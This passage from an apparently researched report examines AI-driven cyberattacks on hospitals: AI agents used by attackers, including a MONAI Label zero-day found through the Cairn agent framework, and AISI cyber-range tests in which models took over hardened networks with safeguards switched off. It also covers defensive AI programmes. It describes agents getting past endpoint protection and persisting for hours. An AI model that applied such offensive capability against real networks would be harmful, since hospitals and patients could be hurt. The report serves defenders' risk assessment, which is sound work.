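On 5 December the FBI followed up with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, not a new and far more powerful technology. President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The FBI had already used the new term in its November alert for agents that mostly ran on DeepSeek's cheaper models.

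In its December notice, the FBI now describes ARTEX as one example of a wider move towards "largely automated" attacks. It says attackers have run such campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It does not mention health care by name when describing the targets.

*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted and announced no arrests. Earlier the same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Neither agency gave a number, so their statements show that these attacks happen regularly but not what share of all attacks they make up.

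### The MONAI Label zero-day

Amazon's account of an attack in September 2026 gives the clearest view of how an attacker and AI agents divide the work. The attack involved MONAI Label, a free tool that researchers use to mark up medical scans and train AI models on them, but the confirmed victim was a university in East Asia, not a hospital. No public account suggests that the attack affected any patient's care.

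Amazon's investigators learned about the attack because the attacker had left a control panel on the internet without a password. The panel was part of Cairn, another free program that coordinates AI agents, and it held the attacker's instructions and a history of what the agents had done. Without such records, investigators usually have to work out an attacker's methods from damage on the victim's side.

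The attacker gave the agents the targets' network addresses and told them to gain control of a server. The agents then planned each step themselves and changed their plan when something failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that much of this work was unsuccessful. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, also without success.

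The attackers' AI agents got in through a flaw in MONAI Label that nobody had publicly reported. They took about 11 minutes to work out how the software's interface was organised and begin writing files to the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). They gained full control of the server only in a later session. The "11 minutes" in headlines therefore covers the discovery and first use of the flaw, while the whole campaign lasted about 48 hours.

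Later the attacker gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which used the same software. Greig reports that the attacker breached this university too, but according to The Hacker News, Amazon believes this happened but has not confirmed it. Amazon linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the instructions, the time zone and the choice of targets. It did not identify a group or establish that a government was involved.

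Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, warning or database entry for it. That makes this case more significant than JadePuffer, whose agent relied on published flaws.

Fixing the flaw took much longer than the attack. Amazon began its investigation on 10 September, and the volunteers and researchers who maintain MONAI Label added a fix to its source code on 19 October. On 21 November they still had not released a corrected version for users to install. By 24 November CISA had added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the US government had told its agencies to patch it, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026).

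The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but losing a research server need not affect treatment on a ward. The danger to a hospital would depend on what else the server could reach. If a teaching hospital ran MONAI Label on a computer connected to its main image archive, an intruder could try to move from that computer to the archive. Network segmentation would make that harder, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

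Other companies besides Amazon have reported attackers using Cairn. Google saw it used against American aerospace companies, and the security company Gambit Security described a group that used it to break into online shops for money. Eyal Sela, who led Gambit's research, considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX because it is a general problem-solving tool with no built-in approach to hacking, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

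### What AI added and what people still did

The reported cases differ a good deal in how much attackers left to AI.

| Case | Work done by AI | Work done by people | Connection with health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Helped break in, selected data, drafted ransom notes | Set the aim and directed the campaign | Health care organisations among the victims |
| JadePuffer | Carried out the attack, from break-in to ransom note | Set up the agent; any supervision is unknown | None known |
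| Industrial controllers | Wrote attack scripts | Planned the activity | Hospitals use similar controllers |
| ARTEX | Found weaknesses, broke in, copied data | Set the targets and goals | Health care among ten targeted sectors |
| MONAI Label | Found and used an unknown flaw | Chose the targets and goal, supplied a connection to the second network | Medical research software at a university |

Speed is the best-documented change. In the MONAI Label case, Amazon's record of the agents' actions showed them working for 16 hours without a break. A small gang cannot easily work in shifts, and a person who has failed a hundred times is likely to give up or move on, but an agent can keep trying for the cost of running the model.

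That persistence also explains the increase in scale. Meyers told ABC News that AI tools do what human hackers would do, but faster and against more targets, and that the tools had not come up with new types of vulnerability. The MONAI Label attack is consistent with this, because the agents found a new example of a familiar kind of mistake. Protections designed for that kind of mistake still work, which is mildly reassuring for hospitals, though less so for one with thousands of old devices that may contain such mistakes.

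There is less evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out serious attacks. The FBI says ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations, and Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News that even his grandmother could use it. But someone who can start the tool won't necessarily succeed with it. Some of the best-known ARTEX users are state-backed hackers, who were already skilled. JadePuffer suggests that less careful attackers may destroy data without managing to collect a ransom.

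People's choice of target still matters because a gang can tell its AI agents to avoid hospitals, but this safeguard is unreliable. An agent told to find any weak server could hit a hospital by mistake, as the Düsseldorf attackers apparently did, and its operator might not notice until the hospital had shut its systems down.

### Has AI-run hacking disrupted patient care?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an AI-assisted attack on hospital operational technology. The closest report is of the 2025 extortion campaign, in which the attacker stole data from health care organisations. The FBI also lists health care among the sectors that ARTEX users had targeted. Neither account describes a hospital cancelling treatment or diverting ambulances.

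Many ordinary attacks have disrupted care during the same months as the warnings about AI, but the timing alone does not link them to AI. On 26 October 2026, for instance, a cyberattack led the University of New Mexico's hospital to divert ambulances and its medical school to cancel classes. The diversion lasted two hours, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). A new ransomware gang called BYOD claimed to have reached 36,000 systems and patients' data, while the hospital's managers said the attack had affected only staff computers and similar devices, not its main servers.

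The university said two days later that all its facilities were working again and that it had not paid a ransom. *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026) reports that the gang posted several apologies. The FBI was still examining the evidence in late October. Nobody has publicly confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack, and its timing during the spread of ARTEX does not show that they did. The same is true of the autumn attacks in Guadeloupe and Nebraska.

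The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because hospitals do not report every attack. The Health Management Academy, an American organisation for health care executives, used news reports and announcements to count 65 cyberattacks that had disrupted patient care since 2022. It found that some of them did not appear in reports to the federal government (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*).

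Even a hospital that reports everything may not know whether its attacker used AI. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the criminal was using its service. Amazon could read the MONAI Label instructions because the attacker forgot to set a password, and Sysdig had the commentary that JadePuffer's agent left in its code. A careful attacker running a downloaded model would leave investigators none of this evidence. The hospital would see a fast intrusion, and its staff would be trying to restore the laboratory system before they had time to consider whether AI was involved.

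## What do tests show AI can do against networks and devices like a hospital's?

By December 2026, AI agents had taken over a well-protected simulated company network without human help, typically for less than $500 in model usage. In another test, agents broke through to industrial equipment in a laboratory and moved it. None of these tests involved infusion pumps, patient monitors or staff trying to stop the attack, so they are better evidence about a hospital's office computers than about its medical devices.

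### How a cyber range test works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. Testers fill it with virtual computers, user accounts and security software. They then give an AI agent a set of tools, a computer with some access to the network, and a goal, such as gaining administrator control of a group of servers. The agent chooses its own actions until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

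The budget is usually a number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Testers repeat the test several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If they have planted a route through the network, they can also count how many of its steps the model completes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, planted a 32-step route in a range called The Last Ones and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. A model that stops at step 22 has completed most of the attack, even though it has not solved the range.

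AI models score considerably higher on these tests when they have a larger budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers doubled the budget, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, also found higher success rates with larger budgets. A failure therefore shows only that the model could not do the task within that budget, and a criminal may be willing to spend more.

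### AISI's results from April to December 2026

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial) | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
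| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the model, and it was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack similar networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

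AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. The longer trend is clearer. AISI also measures the length of task that models can complete alone 80% of the time, judged by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

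That measure was already reaching its limit. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI had to build something harder.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its internal traffic is encrypted or signed. It also has a dedicated computer for administrators' work and endpoint protection software, which watches each computer and blocks suspicious activity.

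AISI gave the models a computer on the network but no passwords for the company's systems, and set them the goal of gaining administrator control of the research section. It did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to complete the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

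The model may not always succeed, but twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if its true success rate in this network were below about 78%. Even 78% would be a very high rate against a network whose builders had tried to make it secure. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A defence that relies on attackers knowing only published methods would be poorly suited to stopping them.

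### Conditions that helped the models

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary user of the public versions should not expect the same help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states this limit in its abstract. The results show what the models can do without those safeguards, which is what a tester needs to know to judge how dangerous a stolen or unprotected copy would be.

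Safeguards also offer little protection against models that people can run themselves. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment in July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer limited to a few closed models. Mythos Preview first did this on AISI's range only in April. AISI has so far published results on the much harder Zero Energy only for OpenAI's models.

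A mistake in the set-up matters more for interpreting the score. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers before reaching its protected internal systems, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. The runs are good evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold near its centre, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. A single malicious email can provide a foothold, as one did in Ireland.

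The network was also easier to attack than it looked. Its software had no updates from September 2026 or later, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. But AISI noted that the agent could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance.

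Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes work with OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular chose challenges of varying difficulty to measure progress, so 38% is not the chance of breaking into a typical real system. Still, the model failed at many security tasks in the same period that it solved Zero Energy every time.

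### Tests with industrial equipment

Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology, involves a seven-step attack that ends at an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April because it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial controllers. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts the following month.

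That order of difficulty matters for hospitals, where attackers also tend to reach equipment through office computers. If a model can now get through them more reliably, it will have more chances to attack the equipment behind them. However, Cooling Tower had no defenders, and AISI started the model inside the network.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy and government contractor, tested AI agents on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from a break-in at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

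Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so a frightening result helps its business. A model may also need several attempts to meet an objective once, so meeting every objective doesn't show how often attempts succeed. The most useful finding for hospitals is that the agents figured out systems they did not know. Building controls are obscure, but that will probably slow an AI agent much less than it has slowed criminals.

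Changing what a machine does is still easier than using it to cause a particular injury. An AI agent might find a way to change a fan's speed without any information on which operating theatre the fan serves or whether anyone is in it.

### Finding flaws in device software

Forescout, which sells tools for finding and controlling devices on networks, tested whether AI could find flaws in the software inside connected equipment. Its researchers built a tool around generally available models and gave it a limited budget (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*). They examined ten components that handle network communication in medical devices and many other products. The software affected by URGENT/11 had the same function.

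In 90 hours of work, the study found 99 flaws that Forescout validated, 66 of them new. Forescout estimated that the same work would take about nine months by hand. If that means one person working full time, AI was about 16 times as fast. The speed-up depends on what each figure includes, because checking whether an AI-reported flaw is real may take a person a long time.

The 66 new flaws are stronger evidence than the other 33, because a model may have read about known flaws during training but could not have remembered ones that nobody had reported. Forescout benefits if hospitals worry about vulnerable devices, but other researchers can check a software flaw, so the count is harder to inflate than an answer in a customer survey. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, treats the result as a sign of both AI's growing power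 and the continuing weakness of critical infrastructure.

Some of the flaws were in discontinued devices whose makers no longer exist or no longer support them. Faster discovery of flaws will more often force hospitals to choose between isolating such a device and replacing it.

However, finding a flaw in a component does not show that an intruder could use it to hurt a patient. The device's maker may have switched off the affected function, or the flaw may only crash a pump's network connection while the pump keeps delivering the drug. Forescout tested components rather than working devices on a ward. The agents that attacked MONAI Label did exploit the flaw they found, but their target was a server, which an agent can examine and attack with far more familiar tools than it could a medical device.

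### How a hospital differs from the test networks

Hospitals are easier targets than the test networks in some ways and possibly harder in others. The tests have measured only some of these differences.

| In a real hospital | Likely effect on an AI attacker | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment is old and often unpatched | Easier | Success on weakly defended and hardened company networks, but not on old medical devices |
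| Segmentation is often weak | Easier | Movement between network sections, including to industrial controllers |
| The network is large and untidy | Easier or harder | Not measured at a hospital's scale |
| Devices use unfamiliar protocols | Harder, perhaps only slightly | Industrial equipment only |
| Security software runs on ordinary computers | Harder | Present in Zero Energy, which the Astra models still solved |
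| Staff notice problems and respond | Harder | Not measured for the Astra models |
| Logins and services depend on outside suppliers | Unclear | Not included in Zero Energy |

#### Old equipment and weak segmentation

When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, Zero Energy's computers were at most a few months behind on updates, whereas a hospital scanner can be years behind. The Astra models had to work out new techniques to get through a well-maintained network, but an attacker in a hospital may be able to use a flaw that has been public since the device was bought.

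Incomplete segmentation probably helps attackers in hospitals too. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* that only 13% of the operational technology segments Forescout analysed were fully isolated, and that medical devices often shared segments with other equipment. The shared segments are a greater concern than the 13% figure, which somewhat overstates the problem because a properly protected segment may still allow a few necessary connections.

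#### Size and clutter

Zero Energy was a small network with no real users and none of the leftovers that build up over the years. A hospital network with tens of thousands of devices has more forgotten servers for an agent to find, but also more dead ends. Zero Energy also ran entirely on the company's own computers, which Zorz notes is unusual now that most organisations use cloud services for logins and security. Hospitals typically use both their own computers and cloud services, so success on Zero Energy does not show how an agent would handle the cloud services.

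*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers some evidence that a network's size could slow agents down. In its test networks, agents missed less visible routes, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and did much better in some runs than others. These results were published in June, before the Astra models, and Zero Energy required the kind of long, persistent work that the earlier agents found difficult.

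#### Medical device protocols

Infusion pumps and monitors often communicate in formats that few people outside the industry know. An AI agent might take longer to understand these devices than an ordinary Windows server, or might give up. Booz Allen's result is a reason not to rely on that difficulty, but it involved industrial controllers rather than pumps, and manuals for common controllers are easy to find. No result from AISI, Booz Allen or Forescout establishes how well an agent would do against a ward's devices.

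An AI would not need to understand hospital devices to cause many of the harms that attacks on hospitals have caused, because locking ordinary computers was enough, as in Ireland. The goal in Zero Energy was administrator control of ordinary Windows computers, which is closer to that kind of attack than to tampering with a pump. An attacker would still have to lock the systems, which AISI did not test.

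#### Staff and monitoring

The largest gap in these tests is the lack of human defenders. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* found that, with defences switched on, agents could alter their methods to get past some protective software but still left warning signs.

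It is not known whether the Astra models are quieter, because nobody was watching for them in Zero Energy. In April, AISI had planned to include active monitoring and real-time response in future ranges. Zero Energy added protective software but not real-time response. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also argues that tests need active defenders, since models may soon solve nearly every network where nobody responds to the attack.

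A security team that disconnects one infected computer at the right moment could stop an attack that succeeds every time in a test range with no defenders. How often this would happen in a hospital depends on who is on duty. A team that watches alerts around the clock would have most of a day to react to the median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

A hospital could also be attacked again during recovery. RAND saw one AI model use access that a different model had already gained, which saved time and money. If a hospital reconnects its systems before finding every change the intruder made, a second agent could continue from where the first stopped. Reconnecting early is tempting when laboratory results are arriving by courier and every hour offline delays treatment.

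#### Mistakes on a live network

Testers can reset a simulated network after a failed attempt, but in a real hospital a failed attempt could accidentally disable a patient monitor. Old medical devices can freeze when they receive unexpected traffic, and an agent that tries hundreds of actions will send plenty of it. AISI scores whether an agent gets in, so its published success rates do not capture this kind of harm.

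## What can defenders do with AI, and can hospitals use it?

AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. They also write some of the fixes, but published results so far do not show that hospital devices get patches any sooner. Hospitals would benefit mostly through their suppliers, because a hospital cannot rewrite the software in its pumps and scanners.

### Finding flaws

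When Google introduced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it said the model had found a critical vulnerability in health care software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). The finding seems to come from Scan for Good, a programme in which Google's cloud security company, Wiz, looks for serious weaknesses in public infrastructure and fixes them for free.

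Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Withholding the name is sensible while a flaw is unpatched, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaw is. The claim is believable, since Forescout used generally available models to find 66 new flaws in device components. But the flaw leaked personal data, so the finding has little bearing on operational technology.

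Google gave vetted defenders early access to Argon, without the usual restrictions on hacking tasks. Google DeepMind's program page, *Fairwind Program*, lists health care providers among the intended defenders. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google began offering the same vetted defenders a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October, and that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark.

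Anthropic has published far more about its own programme, Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. By 22 May the organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Sha Edathumparampil, digital chief of Baptist Health South Florida, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that hospitals were missing from the list of partners, and asked AI developers to include both hospitals and the companies that write their software. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with health care among the newly covered industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not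 name the health care partners, say how many there are or report any flaws they found.

Many of the new partners are suppliers whose software other organisations rely on. If one of them makes hospital software, a single fix could protect every hospital that installs it.

### Checking and reporting what AI finds

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The company's figures for high- and critical-severity flaws show how much work remains after finding one.

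| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which is a good result for an automated tool. But only 75 of the 530 reported flaws had a patch, partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and many had received their reports only recently. Anthropic also acknowledged that maintainers' workload is a more lasting problem. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

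Counts from the same date can differ because they cover different sets of flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) includes less severe flaws in its counts of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches.

The backlog remained nearly five months into the project, when the total had reached 26,153 findings and Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which did not match the ledger. Even 421 is less than a fifth of the findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the ledger is public and anyone can repeat the count.

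Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This gap matters more to a hospital than to most organisations, because treating a flaw as urgent may mean cancelling a morning of scans. If Claude's rating is too high about four times in ten, some patients will have their scans delayed unnecessarily.

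The security writer Bruce Schneier was more sceptical of the whole project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data, objected that Anthropic would not release details, and rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about the lack of detail is fair, although publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Whether Mythos is the best model matters less to hospitals, since several models can already find more flaws than maintainers can handle.

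### Writing the fix

Fixes come much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which scans code and proposes patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies repairing their own software, without having to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

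A pump maker also owns its code, so it has the same advantage as Mozilla until testing and installation begin.

AI-written patches also still need checking, because an engineer who accepted them all would leave many flaws open. Gemini 4 Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security vulnerabilities, and Zorz reports that this tied for first place.

The best public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US military research agency DARPA ran with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws. DARPA reported in August 2025 that the systems had together found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11.

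Team Atlanta won with about 393 points and received $4 million. Trail of Bits came second with about 219 points and received $3 million, and Theori came third with about 211 points and received $1.5 million. Points depended on the number of successful finds and patches and on their speed and accuracy. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

The 43 patches are the combined total for all the finalists, so a hospital supplier that adopted one of the systems should expect fewer. The $152 covers computing for a task in the contest and leaves out most of what a medical device patch costs, such as testing on real hardware, regulatory paperwork and a technician's visit to the ward. The systems also had the source code, which may not be available to anyone if a device has been discontinued and its maker has closed.

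### Testing the fix

A computer can run thousands of automatic tests on ordinary software overnight and flag anything a patch has broken. A pump also needs tests of its motor, alarms and battery, and of what happens when a nurse presses two buttons at once.

AI-written code still seems to need a lot of testing before it goes into use. Google's AI agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating system in a safer programming language, but Google has kept the new code out of live use while it is audited, run in emulation and reviewed. Google has far more engineers for this work than a maker of hospital beds or blood analysers.

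Part of ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme aims to make testing cheaper. When the agency launched the programme in 2024, it announced plans to invest more than $50 million in automated defences for hospitals. A summary of the call for bids by Sweetspot, a service that tracks government contracts, lists "digital twins" of critical hospital equipment, automated detection of flaws and automated development of fixes. A digital twin is a software copy that behaves enough like the real device for engineers to experiment on it. They could attack the copy, patch it and attack it again while the real device stays in use.

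Digital twins would help hospitals test patches, since few have a spare MRI scanner to test on. It is harder to account for the variety of devices. Hospitals buy different equipment from different suppliers, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, and two pumps of the same model may run different versions of the software. If a twin leaves out that difference, a patch that works on the twin could fail on one of the pumps. Building good twins also depends on makers sharing details of their products.

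### Choosing what to patch and when

Hospitals need to decide which of thousands of patches to install first, and at what hour. Siemens Healthineers is building a tool for this called SHIELD as part of UPGRADE. It announced the project in June 2026, with a first-phase budget of $6.9 million and Siemens Corporation, Axonius and Kraetonics as research partners.

SHIELD is to simulate a whole hospital instead of one device. According to the announcement in Hodson, the team will use large sets of medical records to model how patients and staff move between departments, especially imaging and laboratories. The simulation will then estimate what happens when a machine is unavailable because an attacker has disabled it or a technician is updating it. By comparing many runs, the software should identify which systems to fix first and when fixing them would do the least harm. It is also supposed to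 suggest other staff, equipment or appointment times for affected patients.

For example, a hospital might have two CT scanners, one of which needs a patch that takes two hours to install. Patching it on Monday morning would displace eight patients. The other scanner could take five of them, so three would have to wait. If the hospital patched it early on Sunday morning instead, nobody would have to wait, but the flaw would stay open for six more days.

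If a successful attack would delay 500 patients and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 per day, waiting six days adds an average of three delayed patients, which makes the two choices equally bad. The hospital should patch on Monday if the risk is higher and wait for Sunday if it is lower. The simulation can estimate the number of delayed patients from past records, but nobody has a reliable figure for the daily chance that an attacker will use a particular flaw against a particular hospital, so the software could estimate delays precisely and still give bad advice.

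SHIELD could also give too much weight to revenue, which, according to the announcement, it will balance against cybersecurity and patient care. MRI scanners earn a lot for American hospitals, so the tool could keep delaying their patches. Hospitals that use SHIELD should be able to see and change how much weight it gives to revenue.

The announcement describes plans but gives no results. The team says it is working with hospitals ranging from advanced centres to poorly funded rural ones, which would make a later trial more informative. To show that the tool works, the researchers would need to compare hospitals with and without it on how long devices stay unpatched and how many patients' appointments are rescheduled. They should measure the baseline themselves instead of using the 491-day figure.

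### Installing patches quickly

In November 2026, hospitals had to respond quickly to a serious flaw in Java that the security company Calif had found with the help of AI. Hospitals use Java, a programming language, in several ways, including in records software. An attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without a password. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a patch on 17 November, and CISA urged everyone to install it immediately, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026).

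Hospital teams searched their internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for affected copies. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said they were racing to "patch before they hack". CISA warned that Java can be hidden inside other companies' products, where a software inventory may not list it. A hospital could therefore install Oracle's patch on the first day and still have a vulnerable device whose maker had not yet responded.

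Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that the association knew of no effect on hospital operations beyond the work of responding. It was too early to know how many hospitals had finished patching, or whether anyone had attacked a hospital through the flaw. AI had sped up the discovery of the flaw, but hospital staff still had to find copies of the affected software and install the patches.

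Hospitals may have very little time to install patches. During the same month, researchers published more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers began exploiting some of them within 24 hours, although patches were available (Starks, 2026, *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*). The attacks hit decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up to watch for intruders, so they show how fast attackers moved but not that any clinic lost data. A clinic that updates its software once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

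Several hospital technology chiefs want to patch faster for this reason. Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia told Becker's Hospital Review that his organisation was arranging same-day patching with its clinical departments. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expects software to change as often as every night. He wants fully automated testing to keep up, and thinks hospitals should install suppliers' fixes immediately. Brent Lamm of UNC Health in North Carolina had begun warning clinical teams that maintenance might come with less notice.

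Some of the executives Becker's interviewed described why rapid updating will be difficult, though none argued against it outright. Edathumparampil pointed out that clinical systems have to stay available, so they have longer upgrade cycles. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health noted that some legacy systems will never get a patch. He put more weight on segmentation and on practising for downtime.

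Patching too fast risks a bad update. Karolis Kaciulis of the security company Surfshark told Reuters, according to Inquisitr, that "patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable." In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals in several countries cancelled appointments and non-urgent surgery, although no attacker was involved.

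Both sides are right about different equipment. Nightly updates are a sensible goal for office computers and for servers with a working backup, but not for a ventilator in use. Hospitals can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few machines first.

### Detecting intruders

AI-based detection usually starts by learning what normal network traffic looks like. A pump might contact only the server that holds its dose limits, a few times an hour. If it starts contacting other pumps, the software raises an alert. This approach suits medical devices because they repeat the same tasks every day.

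Researchers often report that their detectors are more than 99% accurate, but most of these scores come from public datasets, not working hospitals. Some studies still use NSL-KDD, a 2009 clean-up of data from a 1999 contest. The data came from a simulated military network and includes no traffic from infusion pumps. Newer datasets better resemble hospital networks. CICIoMT2024, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, includes 18 types of attack on 40 medical and other connected devices, 15 of them simulated. Washington University in St. Louis recorded another, WUSTL-EHMS-2020, on a small patient-monitoring test bench.

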